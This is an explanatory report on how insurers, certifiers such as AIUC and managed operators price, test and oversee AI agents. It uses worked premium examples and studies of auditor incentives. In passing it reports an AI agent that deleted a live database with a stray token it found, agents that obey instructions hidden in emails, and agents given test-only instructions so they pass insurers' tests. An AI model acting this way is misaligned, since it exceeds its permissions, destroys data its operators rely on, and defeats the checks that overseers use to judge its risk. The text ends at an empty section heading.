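Severity is the cost of an incident. Insurers can estimate it from past incidents, including ones that did not involve AI, and red teaming suggests how bad the worst cases could be. Probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use. Until there are enough claims to estimate it from, performance evaluations are supposed to provide the figure. Exposure is the amount of use. The system and sector factors adjust the price for the agent's safeguards and the industry it works in, and the accumulation loading accounts for the risk that one fault affects many customers at once.

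Few past claims exist, but in a Gallagher survey cited by *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026), one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI. Gallagher is an insurance broker. Public databases rarely record what an incident cost, so most of the useful figures are in insurers' private files.

The system factor would lower the price for customers who take precautions. Trout and colleagues want larger discounts for stronger safeguards. A defence against hidden instructions that separates the agent's commands from the data it reads, and so guarantees protection against certain attacks, would earn a larger discount than one that only tries to recognise suspicious text. As precedents, they report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 percent after engineers' safety reports, and that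 cyber insurers routinely give discounts of up to 25 percent for excellent security. However, the pricing formulas that cyber insurers filed with American regulators often left out security altogether.

Fire insurance is another precedent. The Insurance Services Office scores American communities from 0 to 105.5 on how well they can fight fires, and property insurers charge less where the score is higher. A related schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to grade how well communities enforce building codes. Trout and colleagues argue that these discounts exist because the schedules work, citing an estimate that modern building codes save $11 for every dollar they cost. That estimate is good evidence for building codes, but it doesn't show how many communities adopted them to get cheaper insurance.

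### The retailer's premium, before and after

Suppose the retailer wants a policy that covers its own losses and its liability to customers, with the usual $100,000 deductible and $750,000 limit. The insurer estimates that one in 400,000 of the agent's changes will destroy a live database. At 20,000 changes a year, the yearly risk is 5 percent. A deletion costs $1 million, of which the insurer pays $750,000, so the insurer's expected claims are $37,500 a year.

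If the system and sector factors are both 1, an accumulation loading of 1.08 and a profit margin of 10 percent raise the price by a fifth, to $45,000. The formula has no term for the cost of tests, monitoring, claims staff and brokers' commissions. Adding $15,000 for them gives a premium of $60,000.

The retailer then spends $30,000 a year on two improvements. Narrower permissions keep the agent away from live databases during most jobs, which cuts the yearly risk of a deletion to 2 percent. Backups that the agent cannot delete, and that staff regularly practise restoring, cut the cost of a deletion to $300,000. The insurer would now pay $200,000 after a deletion, so its expected claims fall to $4,000 a year. The same calculation gives a premium of $19,800.

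Together the improvements cost $30,000 and reduce the expected loss by $44,000 a year, from $50,000 to $6,000. Whether the retailer makes them depends on how the insurer responds.

| Insurer's response | New premium | Share of claims saving passed back (*t*) | Retailer's yearly gain before paying for the improvements |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $60,000 | 0 | $10,500 |
| 25% discount | $45,000 | 0.45 | $25,500 |
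| 40% discount | $36,000 | 0.72 | $34,500 |
| Full recalculation | $19,800 | 1.2 | $50,700 |

The first $10,500 of each gain comes from losses the retailer would have borne itself. With a discount of 25 percent, the best cyber insurers routinely offer, the retailer would still lose money by making improvements that are well worth their cost. A discount of 40 percent would be enough to prevent that loss. Under full recalculation, *t* exceeds 1 because the insurer's profit and accumulation loading shrink along with expected claims.

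Testing the backups also affects the price. If the insurer thought the backups had an even chance of failing when needed, its expected claims would be $9,500 and the premium $26,400. Proof that the backups work would therefore save the retailer $6,600 a year.

An insurer that distrusts its own estimates will also charge extra for uncertainty. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates companies deciding whether to adopt AI, with premiums built from expected losses, expenses and a charge for unusually bad outcomes. It also applies a pricing multiplier of 2.95, which is a setting in the simulation, not a market rate. An extra charge increases the reward for precautions if it depends on the customer's own risk, but a flat surcharge on every AI policy only makes cover more expensive.

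### More use and fewer incidents per use

Insurers usually estimate exposure from a company's revenue or number of employees. Trout and colleagues want them to measure AI use directly, for example by counting requests to a model, much as some car insurers record how far and how well customers drive. They say that, among AIUC's partners, use typically jumps when a company moves an agent from a trial into live operations. A premium based on last year's revenue would not reflect that increase.

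AIUC compared the growth of incidents with the growth of use by combining several kinds of public data from 2023 to 2025 into an index for each. The incident index grew by roughly 100 percent a year and the usage index by roughly 350 percent, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent over the two years.

The incident index combines very different events: AI failures reported in the media, lawsuits over AI, accounts that Anthropic banned, and OpenAI's reports of illegal content. A banned account may be a case where the company prevented harm. The usage index mostly measures consumer use, although it gives double weight to business spending on AI models. It also counts the text that models process, which increases when a model reasons longer about the same task.

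Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy and too short to support strong conclusions, since there are only three yearly points and some series lack figures for 2023. Companies also have reason to hide failures, so the true number in business use is unknown. The analysts recalculated the ratio after leaving out one or two data series at a time, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. The decline therefore doesn't depend on any one source, but every version could still share the same biases.

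The only comparison within a single company shows a smaller change. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold between 2024 and 2025, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by about 12 percent. OpenAI may also have become better at detecting abuse, in which case actual abuse per message would have fallen further.

If the overall trend is right, an insurer that charged a fixed price per request would raise an average customer's bill about 4.5-fold in a year when incidents only doubled, so it would need to keep lowering that price. The index also does not account for the cost of each incident, and Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are growing. Like a premium charged per agent, a price per request would give the retailer no reason to improve its backups.

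### Pricing an agent from the record of its actions

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more detailed method called trace-economic underwriting. A trace is the log of a single run, listing each tool the agent used, the instructions it gave and the order of its actions. The method bases the price on the trace, the customer and the task together, because the same command might be harmless on a test system and ruinous at a bank.

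Software first sorts the actions into classes such as reading, writing, deleting and paying. Fixed rules, not an AI model's judgement, then score each action on five qualities: how hard it is to reverse (α), how much it could affect (β), how uncertain the agent's choice is (γ), how its timing adds to the risk (δ), and how clearly the log would tie a loss to it (ε). The risk score of an action is

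r = α[w₁σ(β) + w₂γ + w₃δ + w₄ε]

The weights w₁ to w₄ vary with the type of work, and σ converts its input into a number between 0 and 1. An action that only reads data has an α of zero, and because α multiplies everything else, the action scores zero. A permanent deletion has an α of 1.00, and a deletion that the customer can restore has an α of 0.70. The retailer's backups would therefore cut the score of a deletion by 30 percent, provided the insurer checked that the agent could not reach them.

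The score for the whole run, R, is 60 percent the average action and 40 percent the riskiest ones, so that a long series of safe steps does not hide a dangerous one. The estimated probability of a loss is σ(6R − 3). The insurer multiplies this by the expected payment after the deductible and limit, and reduces the result if the log is poor evidence of what caused the loss. The premium is

P = 1.05 × expected claim + 0.3 × tail loss + $50

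where the tail loss is the average claim in the worst 5 percent of cases.

Xu and colleagues work through a run in which a coding agent repairs software and then converts a live database to a new format. Eight of its ten actions change nothing. The conversion, which the agent runs without a rehearsal, scores 0.621 and raises the estimated probability of a loss from 5.9 to 22.6 percent. The estimate ends the run at 22.1 percent. With $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453 and the tail loss about $18,327, which gives a premium of $12,324.

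No company would pay $12,324 to insure $29,200 for one job. The price is so high partly because the 22 percent comes from the method's default settings rather than a record of how often such conversions fail. The tail charge is also calculated as if each customer were the insurer's only one, but an insurer with thousands of unrelated customers needs much less spare capital for each. Applied to the retailer's whole year, the formula gives a premium of about $264,000 before the improvements and $28,000 after them. That difference would be an enormous reward for precautions, but the first premium is seven times the expected claims.

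### What the experiments found

No insurer has yet published a body of settled claims involving AI agents, so Xu and colleagues tested trace-based pricing on simulated losses and real logs. They first generated 25,000 simulated runs for four types of customer. The average amount at risk ranged from $2,000 for users who mostly looked things up to $250,000 for financial firms. A single price for all customers differed from the true expected loss by an average of $17,700 per run, compared with $569 for trace-based prices. Under the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run, enough to cause adverse selection.

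The $569 figure is less impressive than it looks. The simulation first drew each run's true probability of failure, then generated the agent's actions from that probability with a little random noise, so the traces were almost guaranteed to reflect the risk. The experiment shows how much a single price can distort a market when risk can be estimated from logs, but it doesn't test whether real logs make that possible.

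The method worked much less well on real logs. Xu and colleagues applied it to 5,000 runs from SWE-smith, a collection of coding agents' work. Given one failed run and one successful run, it rated the failed one as riskier 63.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and 67.6 percent for a neural network trained on the sequence of tools. The run's risk score alone was right 54.8 percent of the time. Rescaling a score does not change how it ranks runs, so the simple calibration that the paper describes cannot explain the difference between 54.8 and 63.7 percent. Failing at a coding task is also a poor substitute for causing a loss, since most failed runs harm nobody.

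The method did better at choosing which runs a person should check. On 1,000 SWE-smith runs, it called for a review whenever the expected saving exceeded the reviewer's cost. It selected 18.8 percent of the runs and reduced the tail loss by 72 percent, to $3,069. Stopping every deletion, database command or financial action meant reviewing 25.7 percent of the runs and left a higher tail loss, $5,018. Both the losses and the reviews were hypothetical, so these savings depend on an assumption about how much of a loss a review prevents. But the comparison suggests that an insurer could ask for fewer, better-chosen approvals.

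Pricing alone left the tail loss unchanged in all of these tests, because the simulated customers did not respond to their premiums. The 72 percent therefore measures the effect of reviews, not insurance. Real customers might respond, and *t* would determine how strongly.

Xu and colleagues also asked an expert to check 300 pre-filled sets of labels, and the expert left 295 unchanged. But when the reviewers judged whether the explanation for each loss was sound, they gave a clear "yes" to only 53.7 percent and a "partial" to the rest. The dollar amounts are based on 31 public incidents, including a trading error that cost Knight Capital about $460 million and a chatbot's mistake that cost Air Canada $812. Xu and colleagues regard their results as evidence about which pricing policies work better, not as rates that an insurer could charge.

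The method is meant only for agents with a defined role, meaning fixed tasks and permissions. An insurer needs many comparable runs to learn which actions lead to losses, and the more kinds of action an agent can take, the more runs it needs. The retailer's server agent would qualify, unlike a general assistant. Narrower permissions would make an accident less likely and the retailer's agent easier to price.

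The meaning of a trace also depends on the job. In coding, a run with many forceful actions is a warning sign. But in a small test on customer-service tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the agents that did very little were sometimes the ones that failed, because company rules had stopped them from acting. An insurer that applied its coding formula to customer service could therefore charge the worst agents the lowest premiums.

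### From the first month to the renewal

A price set in January can be wrong by June because an agent's risk can change during the policy. Trout and colleagues report that the length of task an agent can complete without help doubles about every four months, which would mean an eightfold increase over a one-year policy. The retailer might also give its agent larger jobs, or the model provider might replace the underlying model. The new model could be safer or more dangerous, and the old test scores would not apply to it.

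Trout and colleagues suggest repeating the technical tests about every three months and a full audit every year. A customer that failed an audit would have time to fix the problem, with the insurer's help, before a second round. If it did not, it would face a higher price or lose its cover. These checks are expensive, and Trout and colleagues expect insurers to rely later on telemetry, which is data that a system reports automatically. Cloud hosts and model providers could tell the insurer which model a customer uses, whether its safety filters are on, how often the agent deletes data or moves money, and whether people are actually asked to approve those actions.

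Telemetry would let the retailer's insurer notice if staff restored the agent's broad permissions a week after the audit. That would raise *t* for precautions that are easy to abandon. But the retailer would have to share a detailed record of its operations, and some of the data would come from a model provider that might be to blame for an accident.

Xu and colleagues recommend a clause that reopens the policy after a major model upgrade. This keeps the price accurate, but the retailer bought insurance to fix its costs for a year, and it cannot control when its provider releases a model. A clause letting the retailer keep the old price if the new model passes the same tests would protect both sides better.

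If the agent deletes the database in August, the insurer can compare the retailer's promises with the logs. Suppose the retailer promised to practise a restore every month but last did so in March. If the policy made that promise a condition, the insurer could reduce the payment. Either way, it would have a strong reason to raise the price at renewal. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to require a structured report on the causes before settling a large claim. They add that lessons from claims can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices, by which time many will be out of date.

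The best evidence that close monitoring reduces losses comes from cyber insurance. Among the 20 largest American insurance groups, the quarter of insurers with the lowest loss ratios averaged 29 percent. The gap between the best and worst quarters widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware claims surged. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing cannot explain such a large gap, and that careful selection, required controls and advice must have helped. But sorting insurers by their results each year puts the lucky ones in the best group, and an insurer that picks safer customers lowers its own claims without making anyone safer. Trout and colleagues also cite a German survey in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70 percent over four years, compared with 250 percent across the economy. But companies that buy insurance may have better security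 to begin with.

### Agents tuned to pass

A company whose premium depends on an insurer's tests will prepare its agent for them. Some preparation is useful, such as training the agent to resist known attacks. But the company could also add instructions that apply only in situations resembling the test, or submit a more cautious configuration than the one it sells. Changing the tests every few months makes such instructions harder to write, and telemetry can reveal that the configuration sold differs from the one tested.

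Customers could manipulate prices that are based on traces. Xu and colleagues foresee that a customer might stop a run just before a dangerous action and start a new one, so that the action appears in a fresh log. They would bill such a customer at the risk level recorded before the interruption.

A customer could also lower an agent's estimated risk by padding its log with harmless actions. The formula for R takes the average of the riskiest fifth of a run's actions, but the database example uses only the single riskiest action. With the average, the estimated probability at the moment of the conversion would have been about 14 percent, just below the 15 percent that sets off the example's alarm. If the agent had also read 90 more harmless files, the estimate for the whole run would have fallen to about 5 percent, almost the same as for an agent that changed nothing. Using the single riskiest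 action limits the fall to about 18 percent. An insurer that published its formula would have to look for weaknesses like this before its customers did.

### Insurers that ask hard questions

An insurer with good tests can still lose customers to a rival that does not use them. If several insurers price the same agent from uncertain evidence, the one that most underestimates the risk will tend to quote the lowest price and win the business. The broker may also prefer that insurer, for the same reasons that cyber brokers favoured the easiest forms. Trout and colleagues hope that a common standard would stop insurers from competing by asking for less information, and that customers who share more test results would get noticeably lower premiums. Both outcomes would help AIUC, which wrote one of the standards.

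Insurance for company directors shows that insurers may do little monitoring even in a profitable market. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who bought, sold and brokered directors' and officers' cover in the United States. They found that underwriters asked about a company's management and culture before quoting a price, but that insurers did almost nothing to monitor the company once the policy had begun and had little control over spending on lawyers after a claim. They attributed this partly to the managers who choose the policy, who want protection for themselves without being monitored by an insurer.

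Managers who deploy AI agents could have the same preference, particularly if telemetry would also reveal their mistakes to their own superiors. Monitoring an agent costs much less than monitoring a board of directors, because software can read the agent's logs. Insurers therefore can't cite cost as a reason not to monitor agents, but they still need their customers' consent.

Anaesthesia is the strongest example on the other side. In the 1980s American anaesthetists had a poor malpractice record, and insurers let researchers from the profession study their files of settled claims. The resulting Closed Claims Project looked for recurring accidents and precautions that might have prevented them. Trout and colleagues credit the project with helping to cause a sharp fall in deaths and making insurance easier to get. During the same period, operating theatres adopted devices that monitor a patient's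 oxygen and breathing, and training and drugs improved, so it is uncertain how much of the fall was due to the project.

Anaesthetists benefited from the project whether or not their own insurers priced them accurately, because the whole profession could adopt the precautions it identified. Insurers of AI agents could pool their claims in the same way even if competition kept *t* low. They would give up little by sharing, since Trout and colleagues expect any private store of claims data to lose its value quickly. The pooled data would lose its value quickly too. Anaesthetists could still learn something about their patients from a five-year-old malpractice claim, but a deletion by last year's agent may reveal little about the model that has replaced it. Claims about permissions, approvals and backups should remain useful for longer, because those belong to the deployer's systems and do not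 change with each new model.

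## Certificates and audits for AI agents

Like its insurer, a retailer choosing a server agent cannot see how safe the agent is, and every vendor will call its own product safe. An assurance provider sells an assessment against a standard, which lists what a safe agent and its vendor should do. The provider tests the agent, examines the vendor's records and writes a report. A vendor that meets the standard receives a certificate or a mark to show to buyers. Vendors usually release the report only on request, so many buyers look only at the mark.

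Vendors buy assurance largely to win over hesitant customers. Nat Friedman, who led the first investment in AIUC, used to run GitHub. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune that customers had been wary of adopting GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, because of legal risks over intellectual property. A certificate that reassures such customers is worth money to a vendor whether or not the product is safe, so the certificate's value to buyers depends on how hard it is for an unsafe vendor to obtain.

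### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026 AIUC sent the text of its standard to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the requirements of the 15 July release, which fall into six risk areas.

| Risk area | Requirements in force | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach to what its task needs |
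| Security | 10 | Prevent actions beyond the agent's authorised scope |
| Safety | 12 | Test the system before releasing it |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls, meaning the agent's requests to other software |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs that help explain an incident |
| Society | 2 | Guard against use of the agent for cyberattacks |

Not all 51 requirements are mandatory, and which ones apply depends on what the agent does. AIUC keeps the official record of which requirements are mandatory in an online registry. The submission treats at least five as optional, including a system that flags risky outputs for human review and a way for users to pause or stop the agent, so no vendor has to meet more than 46. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, described all seven data requirements in an earlier version as mandatory.

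Each requirement is divided into controls that a vendor "should" have and others that it "may" have. To restrict unsafe tool calls, a vendor should limit the agent to approved functions, cap the rate and value of its transactions, and log what it does. Human approval before high-risk actions and logs that nobody can alter are only "may" controls. The text does not mention backups, which is understandable because the deployer or its cloud host usually keeps them. A certified agent could therefore still destroy the retailer's only copy of its database without asking anyone.

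The July release contains two requirements for agents that write code. First, the vendor should detect secrets, such as passwords and access tokens, in what users type or paste, keep them out of the code the agent writes, and securely store the ones the agent needs. Second, the vendor should steer the agent towards safe ways of handling logins and database queries, and away from outside software packages that are abandoned or do not exist.

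Cursor's agent carried out the PocketOS deletion with a stray token it came across while working. The new controls on secrets only partly address this risk, because they deal mainly with tokens that users supply or that the agent might write into code. An older requirement, to restrict the agent to approved services, is more relevant. Cursor has since obtained the certificate. According to ConductAtlas, the April version of Cursor's security page listed only a SOC 2 report, and the 25 August version added AIUC-1 and two international standards.

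### From the first meeting to the certificate

*What is AIUC-1?* (2026), by Schellman, the first audit firm that AIUC authorised, describes the certification process. The vendor first decides which agents to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards, help the vendor fix them, and then attack the agent in a series of tests. An outside auditor examines the evidence, and AIUC reviews everything and issues the certificate. Most vendors finish in four to eight weeks.

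According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*, a certificate lasts 12 months, but the vendor must pass technical tests every quarter to keep it. Six requirements call for quarterly third-party tests, which cover deliberate attacks, harmful outputs, answers outside the agent's job, risks that the customer defines, false statements and tool calls. Mindgard, which sells testing software, adds that many of the 5,000 simulated attacks are variations on the same techniques. Even a large number of attacks on a voice agent's conversation would reveal little about how a server agent uses its permission to delete. Mindgard found no public account of what happens to a vendor that fails a quarterly test.

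Some requirements involve no new test of the agent. For the two on harm to society, the main evidence is the model provider's own test results on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The auditor can confirm that these documents exist, but the certificate then depends on tests run by a company that wants the product to sell.

SOC 2 reports and ISO/IEC 42001 certification are two older kinds of assurance. In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a service company's controls over matters such as security and confidentiality, under rules from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, including its policies and how it assigns responsibility. Neither requires anyone to test the agent by attacking it, so a vendor could meet both while selling an agent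 that obeys instructions hidden in an email. AIUC-1's main advantage is that it requires this testing. However, AIUC accredits its own auditors, whereas outside bodies govern SOC 2 and accredit the firms that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

### After the agent changes

Lenny Zeltser, a cybersecurity executive, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard does not define an AI agent. The vendor decides what counts as an agent, which agents to submit, and which tools and data flows the audit covers. Zeltser advises buyers to check that the audited version is the one they will use, and to ask for the latest quarterly results because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

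Like an insurer's price, even a well-defined audit goes out of date when the vendor changes the model, connects another tool or rewrites the agent's instructions. AIUC-1 relies mainly on the vendor to check such changes. The vendor must test important ones, such as a new model, and have a named manager approve them. If the vendor replaces the model a week after a quarterly test, the new version could run for almost three months before AIUC tests it.

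The deployer can change the agent's risk without the vendor knowing. If the retailer buys a certified agent and gives it an administrator's password, the agent can reach every backup, even if the vendor's safeguards still work as they did in the audit.

AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a vendor's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has set up an agent properly, and that certification neither guarantees safety nor transfers accountability. It recommended reassessing an agent after any material change, such as new models, permissions, tools, approval limits or kinds of customer. Only the affected safeguards would need reassessing if the bank could show that the rest had stayed the same. For the retailer's server agent, a change in permissions would mean repeating the tests of tool calls but not the review of its copyright policy.

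AIUC disclosed in the same submission that it profits when companies buy assurance. Its advice on reassessment is good, though it would create more work for firms like AIUC. The advice also implies that companies should not rely too heavily on AIUC's own product.

### A company with five roles

The vendor chooses its auditor, and audit firms compete for repeat business, so a firm that fails too many clients risks losing them to a more lenient one. Schellman now has rivals for AIUC-1 work, including the British Standards Institution, which offers the audit of operational controls in its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. Zeltser has seen promises of "fast and easy" audits damage the credibility of SOC 2, and he expects the same pressure here.

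Audit firms also differ in how they describe their role. Schellman says it assesses clients and never advises them. Sensiba tells prospective clients that they will work with the auditor throughout to gather evidence and identify gaps. Such help can make an agent safer, but an auditor who has spent weeks closing a client's gaps will find it awkward to report that they are still open.

AIUC's position is more unusual because it writes the standard, coaches the vendor, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. According to Zeltser, the security researcher Zack Korman argues that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. A demanding standard would attract fewer vendors, a failed test would reflect badly on AIUC's coaching, and refusing a certificate could lose it an insurance customer.

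Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives the company a reason not to inflate its certifications, because losses on certified agents would fall directly on AIUC. The company also makes both the availability and the price of its insurance depend on audit results, according to Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025).

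### How much of a loss reaches AIUC

The strength of the founders' reply depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Mindgard, citing unnamed media reports, writes that AIUC is not a licensed insurer but a managing general agent, and that a licensed partner, such as Beazley, pays the claims. AIUC keeps a commission on each premium and may earn another if claims are low. These terms are not public, so AIUC's stake is unknown, but an example with invented figures shows how such contracts work.

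Suppose AIUC sells policies that bring in $10 million a year in premiums and keeps a 20 percent commission, or $2 million. The insurer pays $5 million in claims and has $1 million of other costs, which leaves a profit of $2 million. AIUC also receives a fifth of that profit, or $400,000.

One more claim of $750,000 would then cost AIUC $150,000 and the insurer $600,000, which gives AIUC a real incentive to be careful. But AIUC's share of the profit cannot fall below zero, so it bears a smaller proportion of the largest losses. A $50 million disaster would cost it $400,000 directly, less than 1 percent of the loss.

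Now suppose a vendor applies with a dangerous agent, whose expected claims are $300,000 a year. The vendor would pay AIUC $50,000 in fees and $200,000 for a policy. AIUC would earn the fees and a $40,000 commission, but lose $28,000 of its profit share. Before the cost of its tests, it would gain $62,000 by certifying and insuring an agent on which the insurer expected to lose $112,000.

AIUC would still have good reasons to refuse the vendor. If the insurer noticed the pattern and ended the partnership, AIUC would lose its $2 million yearly commission. Even counting only one year of commission, accepting the vendor would lose AIUC money on average if it raised the chance of this loss by as little as 3.1 percentage points. AIUC has also raised $40 million (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*), and its investors would lose much of their money if the mark lost its credibility. The restraint therefore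 comes mainly from the threat of losing partners and reputation. That threat depends on insurers checking AIUC's work, and cyber reinsurers often failed to check their own partners.

The insurance would not cover many losses. A vendor can buy the certificate without the policy, in which case AIUC pays nothing when the agent fails. Even an insured vendor's contracts may disclaim liability for deleted data. The retailer that relied on the certificate would then bear the loss, and neither AIUC nor its insurer would pay.

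AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that governments should require developers to carry liability insurance instead of letting them pick their own safety auditors, because insurers would lose their own money if they misjudged the risk. This argument supports assessments by AIUC's insurance partners, who supply the capital. It supports AIUC's own assessments only as far as those partners pass losses back to AIUC.

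### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, compares the auditors' reports with independent measurements. The auditors reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. The independent measurements put the true figure at 59 percent.

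The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, continued to select and pay their own auditors. For the other half, the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, enough to cover proper measurements. Other engineers later repeated the readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors earned more if their reports matched these checks.

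Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit. The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad auditors with good ones. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements. The regulator could also punish polluters, so a truthful report had consequences, whereas a vendor that fails a voluntary audit can choose not to mention it.

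Much of the design would transfer to AI agents. AIUC already accredits the auditors, so it could assign them to vendors and pay them from a pool of vendors' fees. Repeating the tests would be easier than in Gujarat, because a second laboratory can attack a copy of the same agent without a site visit. However, AIUC could not credibly check itself. An insurer that supplies the capital would be a better choice to commission the second tests, since it loses the most if the first ones were too lenient.

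### When a certificate is bad news

Online trust seals failed in a different way. From the late 1990s, websites could pay TRUSTe for a seal that vouched for their privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (2011) compared sites with and without the seal, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically visited websites and recorded whether they sent spam or spread harmful software.

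Edelman classed 5.4 percent of TRUSTe-certified sites as untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 percent of other sites. The gap remained when he looked only at more complex commercial sites, so the lack of seals on small hobby pages does not fully explain it. Sites with a rival privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau were slightly safer than average, so seals in general were not the problem. TRUSTe checked little before granting its seal, and dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable.

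His measure has a weakness, because SiteAdvisor assessed more than the privacy policies TRUSTe promised to review. A site could honour its privacy policy and still distribute unpleasant software, though visitors who saw the word "trust" probably did not make that distinction. In 2014 TRUSTe also settled a complaint by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly reviews it claimed to carry out.

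A certificate can mislead buyers. Suppose 100 vendors have safe agents and 100 have dangerous ones. The vendors with dangerous agents struggle to reassure buyers in other ways, so 80 of them apply for a certificate, compared with 40 of the vendors with safe agents. Every safe applicant passes.

If the auditor passes 80 percent of the dangerous applicants, it certifies 64 dangerous agents and 40 safe ones. Only 38 percent of certified agents are safe, compared with 63 percent of uncertified ones. If the auditor passes 10 percent of the dangerous applicants, 83 percent of certified agents are safe. With these numbers, certified agents are more likely to be safe than uncertified ones only if the auditor rejects more than half of the dangerous applicants.

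AIUC-1 should do better than TRUSTe's seal because an agent has to withstand real attacks to be certified. Careful vendors may also be more eager to apply than careless ones, at least while the certificate is new and expensive. No published study compares losses at certified and uncertified vendors, so it is unknown whether AIUC-1 attracts safer agents or more dangerous ones.

### Underwriters Laboratories

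Electrical product testing offers a more encouraging precedent. William Merrill, an electrical engineer, inspected wiring for fire insurers at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago. The next year, with insurers' money, he opened a small laboratory to test whether electrical products were likely to start fires. It became Underwriters Laboratories, or UL, whose mark still appears on electrical goods across the United States.

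The insurers who paid for Merrill's early tests also paid when a building burned, so they would bear the cost if he approved a dangerous wire. AIUC's supporters can fairly claim the same ambition, but AIUC gets its money from investors, the vendors it tests and commissions, while another company pays most of the claims.

UL later charged manufacturers, as AIUC charges vendors, and its mark kept its reputation. A certifier can therefore sometimes remain trusted while taking payment from the companies it tests. UL's long ties to insurers and to the local officials who enforced electrical codes helped protect it. It also sent inspectors into factories to check that products still matched the sample it had tested.

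Those inspections are harder to copy for agents because a vendor can replace an agent's model overnight for every customer, while a lamp's wiring is fixed when it leaves the factory. The closest equivalent would be an automatic report to the auditor whenever the model, tools or permissions change. UL's history is also weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat, because wiring, building codes and fire brigades all improved while UL grew, and nobody withheld its mark at random for comparison.

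### What an auditor would have to lose

An auditor has a financial reason to reject a dangerous agent if

qS > G

where G is what the auditor gains by approving the agent, S is what it loses if people discover the mistake, and q is the chance that they do. In the earlier example, G was $62,000. If there is a 10 percent chance that the agent fails and that people trace the failure to a bad audit, the auditor must stand to lose more than $620,000. Some proposals would also give certified developers legal protection, which would make a lenient certificate worth more and so raise G.

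One way to raise S is to make the auditor pay part of each claim. With the figures above, AIUC's share would have to be just over a quarter of every claim for it to lose money by accepting the dangerous vendor. A young company could not promise that for a $50 million policy, but it could for ordinary claims and set money aside to back the promise. Accounting firms already risk losing their licences. Auditors accredited by AIUC can likewise lose their accreditation, but no outside body has that power over AIUC itself.

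AIUC could raise q at lower cost by publishing how many applicants fail, which certificates it has withdrawn and how often certified agents cause claims. Buyers could then tell whether certification distinguishes better vendors from worse ones. Some vendors would go to a certifier that keeps failures private, so large buyers or insurers would probably have to insist on publication.

Buyers could also ask a certified vendor what it pays for its insurance. Neely argues that "the premium becomes the audit" once underwriters price an agent's failures. Buyers can learn more from a premium than from a pass mark, since two certified agents might cost very different amounts to insure, and an insurer that charges too little will lose money. But premiums are comparable only if the vendors' policies have similar limits and exclusions, and the vendors have similar liabilities to their customers. A vendor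 that has disclaimed responsibility for almost everything will pay a low premium however dangerous its agent is.

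## Companies that run agents for others and guarantee the result

A managed operator runs or supervises a client's agents under a service contract, usually with the power to stop them, and may also promise to pay if they fail. If it discovers that an agent can delete live data, it can remove the permission, whereas an auditor can only report the problem and an insurer can raise its price or ask for a change. Companies have bought help desks, server maintenance and security monitoring as managed services for decades, so there are already contracts and lawsuits to learn from.

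### Who accepts duties and who only sells software

Several start-ups sell tools for controlling agents, but the deployer still runs the agent. OECD's *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026) describes a system that predicts an agent's actions and blocks harmful ones. Beinsure's *Kontext raises $4 mn for AI agent runtime security* (2026) describes a company that sells software to control what agents do across a company's systems.

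Cognizant, a large IT services company, takes on more of the work. In November 2026 it said it would operate clients' systems built on Anthropic's Claude models, supplying the licences, the staff and its own tools. Cognizant disclosed no prices or contract terms, according to EconoTimes' *Cognizant Adds Managed Claude Service, Citing Factory Results* (2026). It is therefore unknown what Cognizant would owe a client after a deletion.

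The industry's language suggests a bigger promise. In July Cognizant (2026) offered to place "outcome-owning" staff inside clients' operations, and an article in Fortune (2026) argued that IT providers must move from delivering projects to underwriting operational outcomes. An insurer that underwrites a risk agrees to bear the loss, but an IT company could use the word and still limit what it pays to a few months of fees.

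### Harbor's offer to block and insure

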